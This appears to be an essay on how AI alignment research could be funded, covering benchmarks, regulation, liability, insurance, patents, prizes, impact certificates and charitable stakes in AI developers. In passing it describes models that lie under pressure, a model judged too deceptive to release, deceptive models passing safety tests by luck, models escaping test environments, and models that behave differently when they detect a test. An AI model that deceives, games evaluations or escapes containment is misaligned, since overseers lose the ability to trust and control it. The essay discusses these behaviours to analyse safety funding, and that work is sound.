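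A safety problem can matter even when progress on it correlates highly with capability, as it would if more capable models repeated fewer misconceptions. But developers already spend enormous sums on making models more capable, so such problems will shrink without extra money from anyone else. Investors would still fund work on them because developers want to buy whatever makes their models better, so private money would go towards the research that needs it least. A charity would do more good by funding work on problems that don't shrink as models improve.

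Later evidence suggests that honesty is one of those problems. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Arunim Agarwal and colleagues first asked models what they believed, then pressured them to say something else, which separates lies from mistakes. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Similarly, OpenAI had described GPT-6.1 Astra as state of the art in software engineering and science, as Ray notes, and then found the new version too deceptive to release. Some safety scores only track general ability, but a good test can distinguish safety from ability.

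Good tests are also hard to finance. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a test becomes less useful as models improve. Questions are most informative when they are about as hard as the best models can manage. Once every model gets a question right, it no longer separates good models from bad ones, and questions that leak into training data stop working even sooner. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language test, within 18 months. Replacing the questions gets more expensive each time because fewer people know enough to write harder ones.

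Esposito and Zhang also show why a private company would spend too little on this. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars on a test creates a public benefit of 20√*I* million dollars. The best amount to spend is $100 million, which produces a benefit of $200 million, but a company that can collect only a fifth of the benefit would spend $4 million. These numbers are made up, and the general result follows from the assumption that the company can't collect the full benefit. That assumption is reasonable, since anyone can read a published score without paying. Esposito and Zhang also use data from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers and would gain if developers and governments paid more for them.

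Questions that wear out could help an investor, because customers would have to keep coming back for new ones. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. A company can also charge for secret questions, but it would then depend on fees from the developers it grades, unless governments or other buyers paid instead.

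*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena, which ranks AI models, before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the study. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best result will get a higher score even if all the versions are equally good. The same practice could be dangerous in a safety test. If a deceptive model has a one in ten chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries 27 equally deceptive versions has a 94% chance that at least one will pass.

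## How regulation, liability and insurance create buyers for safety

A developer has little reason to buy a method that protects people who are not its customers, unless the law makes it pay for some of the harm they suffer. The safety test described earlier costs $5 million to run and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which only $3 million would fall on the developer. If courts made the developer pay for a tenth of the other $97 million, the test would save it $12.7 million in expected losses. It could then pay the inventor any royalty below $7.7 million and still come out ahead. A regulator could get the same result by requiring the test and fining developers that skip it.

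The law gives developers a reason to buy safety methods, but an inventor may still earn no royalties. If a free method satisfies the court or the regulator equally well, developers will use that instead.

### Scrubbers and clean air rules

Cottrell's precipitator partly paid for itself by recovering metal. A scrubber, which washes sulphur dioxide out of a power station's exhaust gas, recovers little of value, so power companies buy one only if they have to. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces how American regulation created the market for scrubbers.

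Power stations in London had scrubbers as early as 1926, and the American government paid for research on controlling sulphur dioxide from 1955. Yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were running at American power plants. Congress had passed air pollution laws in 1955, 1963 and 1967, but none set national limits. A much stronger law followed in 1970, and a year later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited emissions from new plants.

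Taylor and colleagues identified 2,681 American patents on sulphur dioxide control, filed over more than a century. Inventors filed at most four a year before 1970 and at least 76 a year afterwards. The number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to 16 during the 1970s, and the cost of building a standard scrubber fell by half over about 20 years.

The study also found that regulation explained 39% of the year-to-year variation in the number of patents, while public research spending explained 4%. This comparison probably overstates the effect of regulation, because Taylor and colleagues chose the years in which they thought inventors would be responding to each law. Patents are also a poor measure of what public research achieves. According to the study, a test facility that the EPA paid for in 1972 was key to the scrubbers now used around the world, and other people could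 build on its results without the EPA patenting anything. The jump from four patents a year to 76 is better evidence that inventors needed customers.

The strictness of the rules affected which inventions people worked on. In 1979 the EPA began requiring new plants to remove 70 to 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Cleaning coal before burning it removes less than 30% of the sulphur, so patents on coal cleaning fell sharply and inventors turned to methods that could meet the standard. An AI rule that today's methods couldn't satisfy might likewise move money towards more ambitious alignment research.

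Once a company can meet the standard, though, it mainly wants to meet it more cheaply. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) used data from individual power plants and found that the pre-1990 rules encouraged inventions that made scrubbers cheaper to run, but found little evidence that these inventions removed more pollution. A developer that has to pass a fixed safety test would also pay for cheaper ways to pass it, but might pay nothing for a model safer than the test requires.

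Inventors sometimes start work before a law passes. The Senate tried and failed to tighten the rules in 1987, and patents peaked the next year. Many experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors had expected tighter rules. Some of them worked on cheap "dry" scrubbers, which they thought every plant would soon need. But the law that passed in 1990 capped total emissions and let companies trade permits, so many plants switched to low-sulphur coal, and the market for dry scrubbers stopped growing. An investor who funds alignment research in the hope of a particular AI law would also run the risk that a different law passes and creates less demand for the research.

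### Radiation overdoses

Bad publicity can also create customers for safety. In late 2009 the American press reported that CT scanners, which use X-rays to make detailed images of the body, had given some patients too much radiation. Galasso and Luo (2021), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents and regulatory clearances for radiation devices with those for other medical devices, before and after the scandal. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among the radiation devices is due to the scandal. They found more patents on ways to reduce radiation risk and more new products.

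The manufacturers did this even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the hospitals had probably caused the overdoses by misusing the scanners (RAJ Devices' *US FDA blames improper use, not manufacturers, for CT overdoses*). So companies may invest in safety after an accident that wasn't legally their fault. It is harder to tell whether the manufacturers were responding to worried customers or to the authorities. Galasso and Luo's *Online Appendices* (2020) show that the FDA also began taking much longer to approve radiation devices, and a manufacturer might have added safety features to win approval.

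In a later article for managers, *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (2023), Galasso and Luo distinguish between safety features that customers will pay more for and features that protect the manufacturer in court. The same distinction applies to AI. Users notice when a chatbot makes fewer mistakes, but they wouldn't notice a better way to stop a model from escaping its test environment. A developer would buy that kind of safeguard mainly to avoid damages, fines or a scandal.

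In both cases, people could measure the harm. A power company can put a gauge in its chimney, and a hospital can read the dose from the scanner. No instrument measures how deceptive a model is, so a regulator or court would find it much harder to reward the developer with the safest model.

### Why damages stop working for catastrophes

A company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident for which it would be fully liable:

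| Harm from the accident | Average harm per year | Average loss to the developer | Share the developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

The developer would pay up to $50 million a year for a method that halved the chance of the trillion-dollar accident, though the method would be worth $5 billion a year to the public. That $50 million is still more than the $31 million that the alignment fund described earlier would need from each success, so research can be profitable even if liability doesn't cover the whole harm. But the developer would have to believe that the accident was possible and that the method worked, and expect to lose in court. A founder who thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 would pay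 only $50,000.

The largest developers are worth much more than $10 billion, so they have more to lose. But at $10 million a life, an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

The kind of liability also affects a company's incentive to do safety research. Under the usual rule, negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts judge this largely by the precautions that were available, so a developer that uses the standard methods gains little from inventing a better one. It might even lose, because courts could then expect it to use the new method everywhere. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so it benefits from any method that prevents harm.

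The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The bill would also cancel contracts that make someone else pay the developer's damages. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union, by contrast, has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, though *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for one after recent incidents with AI agents.

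Existing penalties for breaking AI safety laws are tiny compared with large developers' revenue. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's law on frontier AI caps financial penalties at $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but the penalty alone wouldn't persuade a large developer to pay for safety.

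### Insurers as funders of research

Insurance could make a developer pay every year for a small chance of ruin. Suppose a law required the developer in the table to carry $50 billion of cover. An insurer that expected a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar accident would charge at least $500 million a year. A method that halved the chance would cut the premium by $250 million a year, on top of the $50 million the method was already worth to the developer. The developer would get the saving when it next renewed its policy, whether or not it believed the risk was real.

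Insurance also makes people less careful, as in Arrow's example of a householder with generous fire insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. They can also pay for safety research and share the results. In practice, some insurers have written and enforced safety codes, while others have set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

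Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Companies already lose sales over faults that customers notice, so an insurer has less to add there. Trout also points to frontier AI's race for market share, its overconfident founders, and safety research that is expensive upfront and benefits competitors.

An insurer that pays for research has the same problem, because its competitors benefit too. Suppose five insurers each cover a fifth of the developers, and a $20 million research project would reduce claims across the industry by $60 million. The insurer that pays for it saves only $12 million on its own claims, so it loses $8 million. The other four each save $12 million without paying for the research, and can use the money to offer lower premiums. In this example, an insurer would need more than a third of the market to gain from the project.

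Trout therefore proposes a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, covering the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. By insuring every developer, the mutual would save the full $60 million, so its members would pay lower premiums. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government intervention. If membership were voluntary, a developer could stay out and use the published research for free, so the law would have to make the leading developers buy this cover. Trout would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer with a captive would in effect be inspecting itself.

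Owners of American nuclear reactors belong to a compulsory liability pool. After a serious accident, each owner can be required to contribute to a fund of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others operate. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to pay for research that made their competitors safer.

A mutual would be a convenient customer for an investor with a patented alignment method. It could buy one licence for all its members, and the investor wouldn't have to prove which of them used the method. But as almost the only customer, it could push the price down. It could also pay researchers directly and give the results to its members, in which case the research would get done without royalties.

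The insurer's interest in research would have limits too. A mutual that covers up to $50 billion of damage gains nothing from research that turns a $1 trillion accident into a $100 billion one. It would also pay for work on systems that don't exist yet only if it expected to insure the same companies many years later. A mutual with compulsory membership could be more confident of that than an ordinary insurer whose customers can leave every year.

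Pricing is another problem, because an insurer can lower a premium for a better method only if it can tell that the method reduces the risk, and nobody has records of past AI catastrophes. The Institute for Law & AI says that such risks are hard to model and that insurance depends on liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay damages has no reason to insure against them. Even if the law forced it to buy a policy, the premium would reflect the damages that courts award, which might be much smaller than the harm.

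The insurance developers have been able to buy is very different from what Trout proposes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the real figure was much lower. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the insurer's expected loss on $300 million of cover would be $3 million a year. A method that halved the chance would save the insurer $1.5 million a year, enough for two or three typical grants from the UK's Alignment Project. For that saving, an insurer might check a developer's procedures, but it would probably not start a research programme.

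Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't pay for this study but could benefit if governments required AI insurance. The claim that insurers could price these risks well enough therefore deserves more caution than the argument about spillovers, which doesn't depend on Trout's employer.

### What developers have to buy now

The newest source of demand for safety in the United States is a promise six companies made to the White House. The agreement, signed on September 29, 2026, covers independent audits and internal controls, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continuing a policy of self-regulation. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor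 model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for internal control standards and board reviews. Each company must also set up an internal team to monitor its models but faces no penalty for missing the dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The agreement will probably bring business to companies that test models. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of the six pays its auditor $20 million a year and the auditors spend 5% of that income on research. That would provide $6 million a year, enough for about ten grants of the size the Alignment Project gives, but far less than philanthropists already spend.

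An auditor may need better science, because it can't certify that a model has no hidden goals without a reliable way to find them. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. If the agreement doesn't specify how confident the auditor must be, the developer can hire one that only reviews documents and runs standard tests. An auditor that spent heavily on new methods would have to charge more and might find more problems, and neither would help it win the contract.

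Legal protection for auditors could further weaken their motive to fund safety research. A House draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to undergo two audits a year by state-licensed organisations and shielded the auditors from liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Perhaps few organisations would accept the work without that protection, but an auditor that can't be sued for missing a danger has less reason to pay for research on how to detect it.

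The draft SAFE AI Act would create stronger demand for safety. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

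That liability covers the kind of behaviour that alignment research tries to prevent. For example, if a model broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers, the developer could owe damages even if nobody had told it to. Methods that prevent such behaviour would then save developers money, even if ordinary customers never noticed them.

However, the bill is only a discussion draft. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its sponsors published an outline in November and are still asking experts for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The American clean air laws suggest that a serious proposal can prompt invention before it passes, so some developers may already be preparing. An outside investor would be wise to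 wait, because a change of wording could make a given method worthless.

### Whether the money would reach basic research

Under the current agreement, money will mostly go to auditors, internal teams and documents. Of the likely sources of demand, only a strict standard or a large insurance pool seems able to extend spending much beyond these, and either would support applied research first. A developer that can satisfy the government by adding a monitor will do that before it pays anyone to study why models deceive.

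A strict standard would help basic research most if no existing method could meet it. Suppose the SAFE AI Act's evaluators refused to approve a model until its developer could show that it behaved the same way whether or not it detected signs of a test. Developers might then have to learn much more about how models represent their own situation. With billions of dollars in sales depending on approval, they could afford that work. But they would probably do much of it themselves and also lobby for an easier standard.

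Even with scrubbers, government paid for much of the early research. It supported laboratory work in the 1950s and 1960s and built test plants in the 1970s, while the rules gave companies a reason to turn the results into products. The gains went to companies selling equipment. Taylor and colleagues don't report any royalties going to the people who worked out the chemistry.

They recommend combining public research with standards that officials review regularly, perhaps every five years, so that inventors expect the requirements to keep rising. Five years would be far too long for AI. A standard that rose every year would suit it better and give developers a reason to start paying now for methods they will need two or three models later. But a method that takes ten years to develop would still need a funder whose support doesn't depend on the next deadline.

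## Paying for safety research while leaving it free to use

Suppose a safety method is worth $10 million to each of three large developers and $2 million to each of ten smaller ones, and its owner must charge them all the same price. At $10 million, only the large developers buy it and the owner earns $30 million. At $2 million, all thirteen buy it but the owner earns only $26 million. The owner chooses the higher price, and the ten smaller developers release their models without the method.

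Those ten lose a benefit worth $20 million in total. The high price may also cost the public $50 million, if each of the ten unprotected models causes $5 million of expected harm to outsiders. The owner has no reason to count this second loss. Free use would avoid both losses, but somebody else would have to pay for the research.

### Seat belts and table saws

In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other carmakers use its patent for free. The company credits the belt with saving more than a million lives. But making the patent free was not enough to get people to wear seat belts. American law required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, yet in 1983 only about 14% of Americans wore a seat belt. Use rose quickly after states began to require it in 1984. Volvo could also afford to give the patent away because it made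 money selling cars, whereas an investor who owns only a patent would be giving away everything.

SawStop, an American table saw company, kept its patents. Its saws pass a small electrical signal through the blade. When skin touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake stops the blade within a few milliseconds. The inventor, Stephen Gass, first offered the brake to established manufacturers, reportedly for a royalty of up to 8%. They declined, so Gass and his partners built their own saws. In 2003 they also asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the American regulator, to require such a system on every table saw.

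The regulator eventually proposed a rule that saws could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre per second. According to the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, for a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. Manufacturers had already agreed among themselves to fit better blade guards from 2010, but injuries had not fallen by 2018.

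SawStop's patents kept a competing safe saw off the market. SawStop filed a complaint over Bosch's saw in 2015, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling it. A rule requiring the technology could therefore have forced SawStop's rivals to buy from SawStop. In 2024 the company promised to open one important patent to the public once the rule took effect (Industry Today's *SawStop to dedicate key U.S. patent to the public*). But that May it sued Felder, whose blade-retracting system the regulator's staff had named as a possible alternative. Two of the regulator's commissioners took the lawsuit as a sign that SawStop meant to act as a "gatekeeper" (Feldman and Dziak's 2024 *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak*).

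The CPSC formally dropped its table saw proposal in September 2025 and would need a new one to revive the rule, according to its *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025). Patents cannot fully explain the withdrawal, because the same notice dropped proposed rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. The table saw rule would also have raised the price of the cheapest saws, which cost $129. Some of SawStop's patents have expired, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* describes rivals that avoid the remaining patents, often by using cameras and AI.

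Without the prospect of a patent, Gass might never have developed the brake. But patents made it harder for the government to require the technology. Similarly, an AI regulator could require a free alignment method much more easily than a patented one, because requiring a patented method would let its owner set the price.

### Whether patents slow later research

Alignment researchers build on each other's methods, so charging for those methods could also slow the research. The best evidence comes from two well-known studies of genes, which disagree.

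In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams studied the genes that Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Celera sold access to its data and restricted how buyers could use it until the public project sequenced and released the same genes, a task it finished in 2003. Williams found that Celera's genes led to 20 to 30% less later research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start.

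Bhaven Sampat and Williams then looked at patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019). They compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so luck partly decides which genes are patented. On average, the patents had no important effect on later research.

The kind of protection may explain the difference. A patent application publishes the gene's sequence, and academic scientists often ignore patents. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to sign a contract before they saw the data. If that is the reason, secrecy damages research more than patents do, and an alignment laboratory that patents and publishes its findings would do less harm than one that sells them in confidence.

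Patents may affect software differently from genes, though. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman compared American patents that judges cancelled with patents upheld by other judges who differed in strictness. Cancelling a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The effect appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs or chemicals, and came from small firms building on large firms' patents. This is the closest evidence to AI, and it suggests that a big developer's patents would hold back small laboratories more than an investor's patents would hold back big developers.

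### Charging by size

Patent owners can fairly reply that they need not charge all thirteen developers in the example the same price. If the owner charges the large developers $10 million each and the small ones $2 million each, it earns $50 million and all thirteen use the method. A percentage royalty adjusts the price to the developer's size almost automatically. At 1% of revenue, a developer with sales of $1 billion pays $10 million and one with sales of $200 million pays $2 million.

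Stanford University licensed its patents on gene splicing, the Cohen-Boyer patents, in roughly this way. It let academic scientists use the technique freely and offered every company the same terms, with royalties based on sales. By the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had taken licences and the patents had earned about $255 million. It is hard to argue that the patents seriously held back biotechnology.

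Lowering the license fee doesn't help much when a method mainly protects people other than the developer, because even a modest fee may deter the developer from using it. A developer that gives its models away has little revenue on which to charge a royalty, yet anyone can download its models and misuse them. The Cohen-Boyer patents covered a recombinant DNA technique that had no good substitute, whereas alignment methods usually have several.

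For methods that every developer should use, it therefore makes sense to pay the inventor in some other way:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who loses money if the research fails | What somebody has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Charity or government | The funder | How promising the proposal is |
| Patent buyout | Usually government | Inventor and investors | The patent's value |
| Prize | Sponsor | Competitors and their investors | Whether an entry meets the conditions |
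| Advance market commitment | Donors, and partly the users | Suppliers | Whether the product works and how many people take it |
| Impact certificate | A later buyer, usually a charity | Whoever holds the certificate | How much good the work did |
| Breakthrough Incentive Market | Donors to a pool | Investors in the pool | Whether anyone has solved the problem |

### Buying out a patent

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a way for governments to buy patents in *Patent Buyouts* (1998). A fair price is hard to set because the inventor knows more about the invention than the government does. Kremer would have companies bid for the patent at auction, which reveals what it is worth to a private owner. The government then offers the inventor a fixed multiple of that amount, perhaps double, because inventions are usually worth more to the public than to their owners. If the inventor accepts,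 the government normally puts the invention in the public domain. But it sells a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, so that companies have a reason to bid carefully.

Kremer's example is the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. In 1839 the French government gave pensions to Louis Daguerre and his late partner's son in exchange for the rights, and published the process, which spread around the world within months. Daguerre kept a patent in England, where photography developed more slowly.

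For the method in the opening example, companies might bid up to $30 million. With a mark-up of two, the government would pay the inventor $60 million, and all thirteen developers could use the method for free.

But the right mark-up for a safety method could be far higher. In the earlier safety test example, the developer would bear only $3 million of the $100 million of harm, so a price based on developers' bids would need to be multiplied by about 33. If the highest bid sets the price, a friend of the inventor could bid $10 million too much. With a one in ten chance of having to buy the patent, on average the friend would lose $1 million and the inventor would gain about $300 million. Kremer discussed safeguards against collusion, but they would have to withstand a much stronger temptation here than with drugs. A buyout also requires a valid patent, which many alignment methods can't get.

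### Prizes

A team can win a prize without patenting its work or finding a customer. The sponsor specifies a result and how much it will pay for it, and investors can fund a team's research in return for a share of the winnings.

Suppose 20 teams compete for such a prize. Each spends $600,000, about the size of a typical grant from Britain's Alignment Project, and each independently has a 5% chance of success within three years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, so each team has a 3.2% chance of winning. For investors to expect a 10% annual return, the prize must be about $25 million. The sponsor would pay $16 million on average for $12 million of research.

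A charity that gave all 20 teams grants would spend $12 million, so the prize costs a third more. In return, the sponsor pays nothing if everybody fails and doesn't have to choose between proposals in advance. That could help a field with too few grantmakers, although someone would still have to judge the results. Investors would have to trust the sponsor to have the money in three years and to hand it over, so the sponsor would be wise to put it in a separate account at the start.

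The prizes that alignment researchers have competed for are much smaller. In January 2018 the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize, including Paul Christiano, split $15,000 among six winners from more than 40 entries. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, offered prizes for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check. The center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. None solved the problem. The judges paid for useful ideas, much as a grantmaker would, but only after the researchers had done the work.

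Another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered up to $250,000 in 2022 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could easily measure this by running the tasks on models of several sizes. Eleven entries won $5,000 each and none won the larger prizes. The judges had measured the results correctly, but most did not hold for larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested a much larger model on the eleven winning tasks and found that performance still fell with size on only four.

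The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, awarded $250,000 through its SafeBench contest in 2025 for eight new benchmarks that test AI safety. A good benchmark is easier to recognise than a safe model, and it can be used to judge entries for later prizes.

All these sums are too small to interest an investor. They attracted hundreds of entries because the entrants already wanted to work on the problem or had a salary from someone else.

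### Promising to buy

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes in sufficient quantity. The largest completed one was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to bring the vaccine to poor countries.

Companies could charge at most $3.50 a dose over the long run. Donors added another $3.50 to roughly the first fifth of the doses, to help pay for factories. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target of 200 million, could collect 15% of the money, or $225 million. Receiving countries also paid a small part of the price, so companies earned nothing from a vaccine that no country wanted.

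*Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reports that companies had developed three vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But two of the vaccines were already close to approval for rich countries when donors made the promise. The commitment mainly led companies to build enough capacity and accept a low price, so it provides little evidence about whether investors would pay for basic research in response to such a promise.

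Donors could promise to pay the inventor of an alignment method $5 million for every developer that adopts it, provided the method meets certain conditions. Each developer might add $500,000 of its own to show that it thinks the method works. If all thirteen developers adopted it, the inventor would receive $71.5 million, which is more than the owner could earn from royalties in the opening example. The contract could require the method to be free for everyone afterwards, so that nobody has to go without it.

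Adoption is harder to verify than vaccination. A developer could formally adopt the method but switch it off in most of its products, so donors would need access to its systems to check. A developer would contribute $500,000 only if it benefited, so for work that mostly protects outsiders, donors would have to drop the contribution requirement and lose the signal it provides.

### Certificates and outcome pools

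A prize sponsor must describe success in advance, which is difficult in basic research. With impact certificates, a funder judges success afterward. A laboratory pays for a project by selling an investor a certificate that represents credit for the work. Years later, a charity looks at what the project achieved and buys the certificate for what it thinks the result was worth. Any method the project produces stays free to use, because the certificate gives its owner no right to stop anyone from using it.

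Suppose an investor pays $600,000 for a certificate and a charity buys it four years later for $5 million, a return of 70% a year. If the chance of that sale is one in ten and the certificate is otherwise worthless, the investor loses about 17% of the money on average and shouldn't buy. At those odds, the charity would have to pay $8.8 million for a success before the investor could expect 10% a year. Investors must also believe that charities will still want certificates years from now, when they could spend the same money on new research.

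Trials have been tiny. In 2015, Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace offered about $1,000 a month to buy credit for finished projects. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander and the funding platform Manifund set aside $20,000 to buy certificates in forecasting projects. Trials of this size can test the paperwork, but they can't show whether serious investors would take part.

Optimism, a blockchain project, has paid for past work on a much larger scale, though without tradable certificates. In early 2024 it divided 30 million of its tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. Its voters had to compare hundreds of applications, and in the next round Optimism moved towards judging projects by numerical measures of use. An alignment funder that used such measures would favour popular tools over theory.

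Certificates also have a dangerous flaw. An investor profits if a project turns out well but pays nothing for damage if it turns out badly. *Impact Markets May Incentivize Predictably Net-Negative Projects* (2022), by Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who writes as Ofer, describes this problem. Imagine a project with an even chance of doing $10 million worth of good or $30 million worth of harm. On average it does $10 million of harm, yet its certificate is worth up to $5 million to an investor. Publishing research on how to make models deceive could be such a project. A buyer could refuse to pay for successful projects that were too risky when they began, but that would take discipline.

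Breakthrough Incentive Markets, a proposal from 2025, combine a prize with an investment fund. Donors put money in a pool for solving a specific problem, and a neutral judge decides when someone has solved it. Investors buy shares in the pool and then pay for research. All the investors get paid when the problem is solved, whichever team solves it. Because the payout is fixed, a faster solution gives investors a higher annual return. Investors who get back three times their stake earn 44% a year if the solution takes three years and 12% if it takes ten.

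The investors would have a reason to share results, and even to pay for basic research that helps another team finish. But each would also have a reason to let others pay. Suppose the pool holds $100 million and a $1 million experiment would raise the chance of success by four percentage points. The experiment is worth $4 million to the investors together, but one with 5% of the pool gains only $200,000 and won't pay for it. Only an investor with more than a quarter of the pool would profit from funding it alone. Competing insurers have the same problem with safety research. The proposal sets a minimum investment so that participants can afford research, but it doesn't require them to do any. A pool with three or four large investors, or a contract that requires each investor to spend a certain amount on research, would work better.

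### Money from shares in AI developers

AI profits can also pay for safety research without giving anyone a claim on the research. A charity that owns shares in an AI developer gets richer as the developer does, and can give the money away as grants. Like Knuteson's levy, this ties funding to the success of AI, but nobody has to work out which findings a product depends on.

The amounts are enormous. A tax filing valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, lists the gifts connected with it:

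| Source | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion (end of 2025) | Owns the stake, mostly unsold |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion (November 23, 2026) | Owns 5% of the company; no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic staff pledges | about $23 billion (at $95 a share) | Most staff can't sell yet |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | about $53 billion (at $95 a share) | The same |
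| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion (at the $83 offer price) | Not legally binding |

It is unknown how much of this will reach alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned, though it had received most of its wealth only that autumn. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a $40.5 million round of grants to non-profits, in areas such as civic engagement, that probably made up nearly all of that giving.

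In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the Foundation's chair, Taylor, announced that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The money covers diseases, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes children's use of AI, biological threats and model safety, including "foundational research". In June the Foundation launched more than $130 million of grants for resilience (Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026)). By then the resilience programme had four areas, including cybersecurity. If the Foundation divided the grants equally among them, model safety would get about $33 million, roughly the size of the first round of Britain's Alignment Project.

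Anthropic's fund may support charities or pay groups of people directly, for example to soften AI's effect on workers. The founders' pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares. Staff can put their shares in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, as saying that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

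The OpenAI Foundation's stake and Anthropic's gifts, excluding the founders', come to roughly $310 billion, and even a small part of that would change alignment research. If the owners gave away 4% a year and a tenth of that went to the field, it would receive about $1.2 billion a year. That is more than anyone is likely to raise from royalties on alignment patents, and researchers could publish everything.

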